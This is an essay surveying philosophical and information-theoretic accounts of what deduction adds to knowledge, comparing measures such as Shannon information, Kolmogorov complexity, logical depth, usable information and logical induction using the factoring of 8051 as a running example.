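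Bjerring and Tang argue that this still makes people know too much. Suppose a person has three statements in mind, and sees that the first obviously implies the second and the second obviously implies the third. Within a single situation her probabilities must be consistent. If she gives the first statement 0.95, she must give the second at least 0.95, and the third at least as much as the second. So she respects the implication from the first to the third, even if it isn't obvious and she would get it wrong if asked. By the same reasoning, a fragment that contains a couple of premises and a few rules also contains everything that anyone could derive from them.

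If a defender divided the mind more finely, so that premises and rules were never in the same fragment, nothing would guarantee that someone who knows that Rome is hot, and that Rome has many fountains if it is hot, will conclude that it has many fountains. Elga and Rayo could say instead that nobody attends to all the steps of a long proof at once. That is plausible, but less so for a chess player, who has the whole board in front of her. As the philosopher Zeynep Soysal points out, playing chess doesn't make anyone forget the rules or the positions of the pieces, so the player has everything she needs in one fragment and may still miss the win.

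*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* offers an explanation that doesn't rely on fragments, using a simple machine borrowed from Stalnaker. The machine receives two whole numbers. One part works out whether the first is odd or even, and another part does the same for the second. The machine therefore contains the information whether the sum is odd or even, but no part of it responds to that information. If an engineer adds a component that compares the two results, the machine can produce one output for even sums and another for odd ones. The new component changes how the machine processes information it already contained.

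A second machine in the same article tests whether one formula implies another. It transforms the first formula by a rule of inference and reports an implication if it reaches the second within a time limit. It may get from the first formula to the second in time, and from the second to a third, but not from the first to the third. Bjerring and Tang said fragmentation could not allow this pattern. A single time limit explains the failure, so the machine does not need to have several belief states.

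The article applies this to Lewis as well. If he had a fragment containing both "Nassau Street runs east-west" and "the railway is parallel to it", that fragment would also have contained "the railway does not run north-south". He would then have acted on that belief in some situations, for example by denying that the railway ran north-south. But he may never have been disposed to do so, because he had not yet put the two beliefs together.

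The explanation seems right as far as it goes, and it fits the searcher, who can look at all her premises and still need a moment to draw the conclusion. But it answers a different question from Jago's. It explains why a person couldn't act on information she already had, and treats the gain from a proof as a new ability. The article leaves a full solution to the problem of omniscience for later work. Stalnaker also accepted that computational limits keep information out of reach, and thought of fragmentation as one way this can happen.

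### New reasons and new routes

Suppose the searcher had guessed that the key was in the coat before she worked it out. Afterwards her belief is the same, but she has a new reason for it. In *Justification Logic and the Epistemic Contribution of Deduction*, Nuñez Hernández and Hernández-Quiroz (2024) take this new reason to be what deduction contributes. They use *justification logic*, in which *t* : A means that *t* is a reason for A. If *s* is a reason for "if A, then B" and *t* is a reason for A, then *s* · *t*, the two reasons combined, is a reason for B.

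The searcher might have seen that the garage was unlocked, and her brother might have told her that if the garage is unlocked, the key isn't in the car. Her reason for thinking the key isn't in the car combines what she saw with what he said, so it differs from both. In ordinary logic the conclusion appears to be just a part of one premise, but justification logic puts a label for the reason in front of the conclusion, and that label is new.

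Standard logics of knowledge include a rule that everybody knows every logical truth. Nuñez Hernández and Hernández-Quiroz omit this rule. Their system starts from three axioms chosen by Jan Łukasiewicz, each with its own reason, and one has to derive every other truth of propositional logic from them. For example, from a reason *x* for P and a reason *y* for "if Q, then (if P, then R)", five further lines lead to "if Q, then R", with the reason (c₂ · *y*) · (c₁ · *x*). Here c₁ and c₂ are the reasons for the two axioms used, so the final reason records the steps of the derivation as well as the reasons it started from.

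They prove that a conclusion follows from given premises exactly when the system contains a reason of this kind for it. The system is therefore strong enough, but it does not represent whether the searcher has found the reason. A suitable reason exists for every consequence of her premises, whether or not she has thought of it. She puts the reason together by making the deduction, but the formula *t* : A is the same before and after. The labels do get longer as the proofs do, which Hintikka's model could not represent.

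The logician Marie Duží also attributes the novelty of a conclusion to how we reach it, but she treats this as part of what a sentence means. As Nuñez Hernández and Hernández-Quiroz describe her view, a meaning is a *construction*, an abstract procedure for arriving at something. "17 × 19" and "323" stand for the same number, but only the first specifies a multiplication. On her account, "17 × 19 = 323" carries *analytic* information, because it shows how to reach the truth, but no information about the state of the world. The construction of a valid argument's conclusion may not occur in the premises, in which case it is new and useful because we have to discover it.

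On this account the multiplication has content, whereas Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures assign it none. But the account gives odd results as a test of which deductions are informative. The construction of "it is in the coat" already occurs in the searcher's premise that the key is in the drawer, the coat or the car, so her conclusion would not count as new. If she then inferred "it is in the coat or cabbage makes people immortal" from "it is in the coat", that would count as new, although it would be useless. So whether a conclusion contains a new construction does not determine whether the reasoner has found something out.

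*Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information Through Proof-Theoretic Semantics* (2026) makes inference part of the definition of information. Collinson, Eckhardt and Pym start from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that information must be about something, be true, and be able to reach a receiver who can come to know it. They replace the requirement that it be true with the requirement that one can infer it. Their basic unit, the *inferon*, resembles a simple statement, such as "the garage is open", together with rules for inferring some simple statements from others. A message gives someone information if she can derive the statement from the rules that come with it and the rules she already has.

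A thermometer reading gives information about the temperature only to someone who already accepts that the instrument is fairly accurate. A person who doesn't accept this lacks the rules needed to get from the reading to the temperature, and so receives only a number.

Because the account makes information depend on the receiver's rules, it explains why the same message can inform one person and not another. It does not yet explain why two people with the same rules can differ when only one of them has done the derivation, because derivability, like implication, holds whether or not anybody notices it. Collinson and colleagues describe their paper as a first step, and one extension they propose would attach proofs to the theory. That might bring the theory closer to justification logic and leave the same question about who has found the proof.

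In *Deduction and ampliativity*, Ippoliti (2024) argues that the usual defences of the claim that deduction adds content all fail if adding content means that the conclusion contains genuinely new information. Some defenders point out that no mechanical method can always tell whether a statement follows from a theory's axioms, or that consequences can surprise people. Others appeal to the new individuals that a proof needs, as Hintikka did, or say that inferences which do add content are really deductions with unstated premises.

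By that strict standard he must be right, since a valid conclusion rules out no possibility that the premises left open. But his argument against Hintikka and Jago depends on a definition of novelty that they reject. They argued that a reasoner who isn't omniscient also has logically impossible alternatives to exclude.

Ippoliti makes a more interesting criticism of the weaker claim that a deduction establishes new relations between things already known, for instance between a theorem and the axioms. Mathematicians often reprove theorems, and Pythagoras' theorem has hundreds of proofs. If the purpose of a proof were to connect the theorem to the axioms, one would be enough. Ippoliti concludes that people who think of mathematics as deriving theorems from axioms can't fully explain why reproving theorems is necessary and useful.

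Justification logic can record that a second proof adds something, because it gives the theorem a different label. But it would also give a different label to a proof that only contains pointless extra steps. Mathematicians value a second proof when it uses weaker assumptions or a method that works for other problems, and the label doesn't show whether the new proof does either.

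## Can the gain be measured by the work a deduction takes?

A method that applies to other problems saves mathematicians work, which we can count. Perhaps we can measure what a deduction adds by the work it takes, or by the work it saves anyone who hears the result.

The only prime factors of 8051 are 83 and 97. Because the number determines its factors, learning them does not narrow the range of possibilities for someone who already has the number. But she still has to find them. If she divides by each prime in turn, starting with 2, she succeeds on the 23rd division. Checking the factors takes one multiplication. For the product of two 50-digit primes, the same search could take about 10⁴⁸ divisions, while the check would still take one multiplication.

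The figure of 23 depends on the method. Since 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², the identity *a*² − *b*² = (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*) gives the factors 83 and 97 at once. Anyone who wants to measure a deduction by its work has to specify who does the work and how.

### Measures that ignore the work

Claude Shannon's information theory (1948) measures how much a message reduces its receiver's uncertainty. Suppose a sender picks two different primes below 100 at random and sends only their product. There are 25 such primes and so 300 possible pairs, and singling out one pair takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. No two pairs have the same product, so the product carries all 8.2 bits.

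The receiver then factors the product. The *data processing inequality* implies that she cannot learn anything more about the sender's choice by doing so. If *Y* is what she wants to know, *X* is the message and *t* is any calculation, then I(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*), where I is Shannon's measure of how much she can learn about one thing from another. Anything she could predict from the result, she could also have predicted from the message by doing the calculation first, so the inequality holds however much work the calculation takes.

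The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) treats a formal theory as an algorithm that generates its theorems one after another. A program can produce the *n*th theorem by running this algorithm until it reaches that theorem. The program consists of a fixed part and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. The millionth theorem therefore needs only about twenty bits beyond the fixed part, however long its proof. A program that is also given the question needs even less, because the same factoring program works for 8051 and for a number with a thousand digits.

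Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures, which weigh the possibilities a statement excludes, assign the factors a value of exactly zero. None of the three measures depends much on the proof system. A different system lists the theorems in a different order, but this changes each theorem's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits.

Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be calculated in general. Gregory Chaitin showed that a theory whose theorems are all true cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain limit, though infinitely many strings do. For most natural choices of theory, the limit is at most about 100,000 bits.

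### Bennett's logical depth

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that does count calculation. He observed that a record of coin tosses contains a lot of information but has little value. A table of the moon's positions for the next hundred years contains no more information than the laws of motion and some starting conditions, but it saves its owner the calculation. Bennett's *logical depth* measures that calculation. It is unrelated to D'Agostino and Floridi's depth, which counts nested suppositions.

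*Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) reproduces Bennett's tentative definitions of depth. The first is the running time of the shortest program that produces an object. But a program only one bit longer might run a million times faster, so Bennett allowed any program up to a chosen *s* bits longer than the shortest and took the time of the fastest. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because no program is likely to be much shorter than one that contains the whole list and prints it. The digits of π are deeper, because a program much shorter than the list of digits has to calculate them. Bennett also proved a *slow-growth law*, summarised in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), under which no quick calculation can turn shallow objects into deep ones.

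For the factors of 8051, the measured gain is almost zero. A program needs only about seven bits to store the number 83, so if *s* is at least that large, the fastest permitted program prints the answer without dividing anything. For the product of two 500-digit primes, storing one factor takes about 1,660 bits. If *s* is 100, no permitted program has room for the whole factor, so the program has to calculate it. The depth is then the time the fastest permitted program takes to factor the product.

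Logical depth depends on the length of the answer. A yes-or-no answer is one bit long no matter how hard the question was, and a program can print the statement of Fermat's last theorem immediately, so the theorem is shallow by this measure.

*Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) describes a related measure called *computational depth*, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an output within a given time, minus the length of the shortest program that produces it with no time limit. The difference is how many bits of help would make up for the lack of time. If the limit is too short for factoring, a program that prints the 500-digit primes must contain a large part of their digits, as far as anyone knows. These measures count the running time of any program with the right output, even if it proves nothing, so they do not refer to a proof system.

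### What a limited observer can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so in Shannon's sense they contain as much information about the opponent's plans as the plain text does. But they are nearly useless to a real eavesdropper, whose computing power is limited.

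Xu and colleagues therefore fix a set of methods, V, that an observer can use to make predictions. Each method assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and its loss is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability it gave to the true answer. The *usable information* in a message is how much the message reduces the smallest average loss the observer can achieve. V must allow her to ignore the message. If V contains every possible method, usable information is the same as Shannon's.

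For example, suppose a sender tosses a coin and sends 8051 for heads and 4331 for tails. The observer can look only at the last digit of what she receives. Both numbers end in 1, so the best she can do is give heads a probability of 0.5, with or without the message. Her loss is 1 bit either way, so the usable information is 0. If somebody factors the number for her and writes "83 × 97" or "61 × 71", the last digit is 7 for heads and 1 for tails. Her loss with the message falls to 0 and the usable information rises to 1 bit, while the Shannon information stays at 1 bit.

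Xu and colleagues conclude that calculation can create usable information, in violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more cautiously that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. They differ only in wording, since both accept that processing does not increase information by Shannon's measure but lets the observer do more with it.

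The measure captures the difference between multiplying and factoring. If V contains every method that runs in polynomial time, an observer who knows two large primes can learn everything about their product, but as far as anyone knows, she can learn far less about the primes from the product.

However, usable information does not work for a single mathematical question. Suppose the question is always to factor 8051. One method is to answer "83 and 97" without looking at anything. If V contains this method, the loss is already 0, and no message or calculation can reduce it. The definition uses the best method in V, regardless of how the observer would find it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for individual cases, which is negative when the observer would have done better to ignore the message. But this version also relies on methods fitted to a range of cases.

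### Counting steps from the premises

Qiu, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric*, measure how far a conclusion is from a given set of premises. A premise has depth 0, and any other statement is one level deeper than the deepest statement used to infer it directly. In the argument about the key, "it is not in the car" and "it is in the coat or the car" each have depth 1, so "it is in the coat" has depth 2, although the derivation has three steps. If the searcher had already stored "it is not in the car", only two steps would remain.

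Qiu and colleagues relate this depth to Kolmogorov complexity. One can describe a conclusion by listing which earlier statements each step uses. With 1,000 premises and 100 steps, naming a statement takes about log₂ 1,100 ≈ 10.1 bits. If each step uses two statements, the list takes about 2,000 bits, so the conclusion's complexity cannot be much greater.

A conclusion's complexity can be much smaller than its depth. In a chain of a thousand statements, each implying the next, the last has depth 999, but its position in the chain identifies it and takes only 10 bits to write. Depth and complexity match only if each depth has so many conclusions that most have no shorter description. Qiu and colleagues prove that this condition holds for conclusions that join unrelated premises with "and", such as "fact 12 and fact 77 and fact 3". These need many bits only to specify which facts somebody picked,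 and we wouldn't normally call them discoveries.

The theory also assumes that a mechanical test can determine what follows from the premises, which is false for full first-order logic. It requires each statement to have one standard inference that leads to it, and the number of steps to be roughly proportional to the depth, which often fails when a proof has many branches. To link their measure to Bennett's, Qiu and colleagues add a "no proof shortcut" assumption, that no program can output a conclusion much faster than one could write out a proof of it. This excludes cases like Boolos's inference in first-order logic, where the proof is long but a program can print the conclusion at once. The proof is short in second-order logic, so derivation depth depends heavily on the proof system.

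Jianfeng Xu, one of the three, thinks this kind of dependence is appropriate because the value of a message depends on what the receiver can infer. *Rate-Distortion Theory for Deductive Sources under Closure Fidelity* (Xu, 2026) calculates how many bits a sender needs if the receiver can reason. Suppose each report is one of three equally frequent statements: Ann is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Carl, or Ann is taller than Carl. If the receiver can't infer anything, the sender needs log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits per report. If the receiver can take one step of inference, the third statement is redundant, so the sender can replace it with either of the others and needs only two thirds of a bit per report. One step of inference therefore saves 0.92 bits per report.

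Xu and Li (2025), in *Information Physics of Intelligence*, try to measure the energy and time a derivation takes. They argue that beyond a certain threshold, deriving a result again takes fewer resources than storing it. They rely partly on Landauer's principle, that erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. But Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation without erasing anything along the way, so the principle sets no minimum energy for a step of deduction.

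de Araújo (2014), in *A quantitative approach to semantic informativity*, counts changes to a database instead of steps. A deduction is more informative if making its conclusion true requires more insertions and deletions, and if more of its premises are relevant. In the companion paper *Semantic information and artificial intelligence* (2014), the first factor works the other way, and a conclusion that needs fewer changes scores higher. The inference from "Avenida Paulista is a street" to "there is a street" then gets the maximum score of 1, while an inference that applies a general rule to a new case gets 0.17. This is the wrong order for a measure of what deduction teaches people.

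### Prices for unproved statements

A person factoring 8051 starts out uncertain about the answer and becomes less uncertain as she works. From 1950 onwards, the statistician I. J. Good argued that probabilities can change through thought alone, and he later called such probabilities *dynamic*. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for these changes because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of her beliefs.

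Suppose someone knows only that 8051 is not prime. Its smallest prime factor is then at most 89, which leaves 24 candidates. If she considers them equally probable, she needs log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits to identify the factor. She tries the primes in order, starting with 2, which leaves 23 candidates and gains her 0.06 bits. The 22nd division leaves two candidates and gains her 0.58 bits, and the 23rd identifies the factor and gains her 1 bit.

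By this measure, the deduction adds 4.6 bits, whereas Shannon's measure gives zero. But the figure reflects how uncertain she was at the start, not how much work she did. If a friend had suggested trying 83 first, she would have gained the same 4.6 bits from a single division. The figure also depends on her starting probabilities, and equal probabilities are unreasonable here because neither 2 nor 5 divides a number that ends in 1.

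*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for probabilities of this kind. Every day, a hypothetical reasoner sets a price for each statement in a formal language. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. A slow process publishes theorems one after another, and traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. The reasoner meets the *logical induction criterion* if no trader with a strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

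This rules out many kinds of bad reasoning. If the reasoner kept pricing two incompatible statements at 60 cents each, a trader could repeatedly sell one share of each for $1.20 in total and never owe more than $1. If the price of a statement kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 and back, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must eventually settle. If there is no efficient way to predict distant digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents as *n* grows.

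Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can meet the criterion. Their algorithm lists all the permitted traders, limits their budgets and combines them into one firm, in which traders further down the list count for less. Each day it finds prices at which the firm can make almost no profit. They call the algorithm "ultimately impractical", because it uses computing power inefficiently and its prices may take an extremely long time to become accurate.

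No reasoner that meets the criterion can guarantee when its prices will be accurate. Suppose one could calculate, for any level below $1, a deadline by which a theorem's price must pass that level. A non-theorem's price settles below $1, so it would miss one of these deadlines. One could then tell theorems from non-theorems by watching prices while searching for proofs, but Church and Turing showed that no method can do this for theories of this strength.

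The number of bits gained does not measure importance either. Garrabrant and colleagues mention the Riemann hypothesis, unproved when they wrote, as a conjecture with quite a bit of evidence for it. Someone who gave it a probability of 0.95 would gain only 0.07 bits from learning that it was true, but 3.3 bits from learning an arbitrary digit of π.

### Knowing how to answer

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) doubts that knowledge consists mainly of individual facts. In an example he takes from Stalnaker, most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but can't quickly find the prime factors of 1591, although the answers to both questions have the same content. Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means knowing how to answer a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. People know a fast method for multiplying but not for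 factoring, so they can know one answer without the other.

Aaronson also uses this idea to explain what mathematicians mean by a "known" prime. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43112609 − 1. "The first prime after that" also picks out exactly one number, but nobody would call it known. A fast method can write out the digits of 2^43112609 − 1, but no one had a comparably fast method that provably finds the next prime.

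Knowledge of this kind can be closed under rules without making a person omniscient. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed some basic functions, such as addition and multiplication, and some rules for building new functions from old ones. For example, a person who can compute *f* and *g* efficiently can also compute *f*(*g*(*x*)) efficiently. Together, the basic functions and the rules produce exactly the functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, which, as far as anyone knows, do not include factoring.

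Measuring the gain by work also helps to explain the value of a proof. A computer can check a proof in time polynomial in its length. If P ≠ NP, no method can always find short proofs in polynomial time, so a proof can save its reader far more work than it takes to check.

Aaronson raises three objections to his own account. First, a person who already knows every efficient method would seem to have none left to learn. Second, the same question can belong to both hard and easy families. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard as a question about large numbers but easy as a question about numbers that end in 0, so a person knows the answer only if she notices the 0. Third, results about growing problems may not apply to a fixed one. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard needs perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, which counts as efficient because the number is fixed, although nobody could carry them out. He concludes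 that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, except in the limiting case where questions grow without bound.

### A dull theorem and a useful one

We can test these measures on two theorems. The first gives the product of two 100-digit numbers chosen at random. Long multiplication takes 10,000 single-digit multiplications, plus the additions. The second is the identity that gave the factors of 8051 at once, and its proof takes about five lines of algebra.

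| Measure | Product of two 100-digit numbers | *a*² − *b*² = (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic information | 0 | 0 |
| Kolmogorov complexity | About 660 bits | Far less |
| Logical depth | Low | Low |
| Usable information | 0 | 0 |
| Steps in the derivation | More than 10,000 | About five |
| Change in dynamic probability | Hundreds of bits | 1 bit, starting from even odds |

None of the measures ranks the identity higher. The multiplication has a high Kolmogorov complexity only because it takes 660 bits to specify the two numbers. Even "*N* = *N*" has a high complexity if *N* is a long random number, which is why *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems* (2009) compares a theorem's complexity with its length. Correcting for length does not make the identity stand out either.

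The identity is valuable because it saves work elsewhere. For 8051, it replaces 23 divisions with one square and one subtraction. For 8061, which is 3 × 2687, it doesn't help. Starting at 90² and trying each larger square in turn takes 1,256 attempts, while trial division finds the factor 3 on the second.

Qiu and colleagues come closest to measuring this kind of value, although they had databases in mind. They treat a derived statement as worth storing if it saves enough work in answering likely questions to justify the space it takes up. When they simulated a memory that also contained false or irrelevant items, favouring statements that support many different questions kept the average work of answering lower than favouring the most frequently used ones, though the results varied more from run to run.

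Applying this to mathematics would require a proof system and a list of future questions with their probabilities. Nobody has such a list, and theorems often turn out to be useful for questions no one had yet asked. For example, Pierre de Fermat used differences of squares to factor numbers by hand in the seventeenth century. The quadratic sieve, a computer method from the 1980s that can factor 100-digit numbers, looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number being factored.
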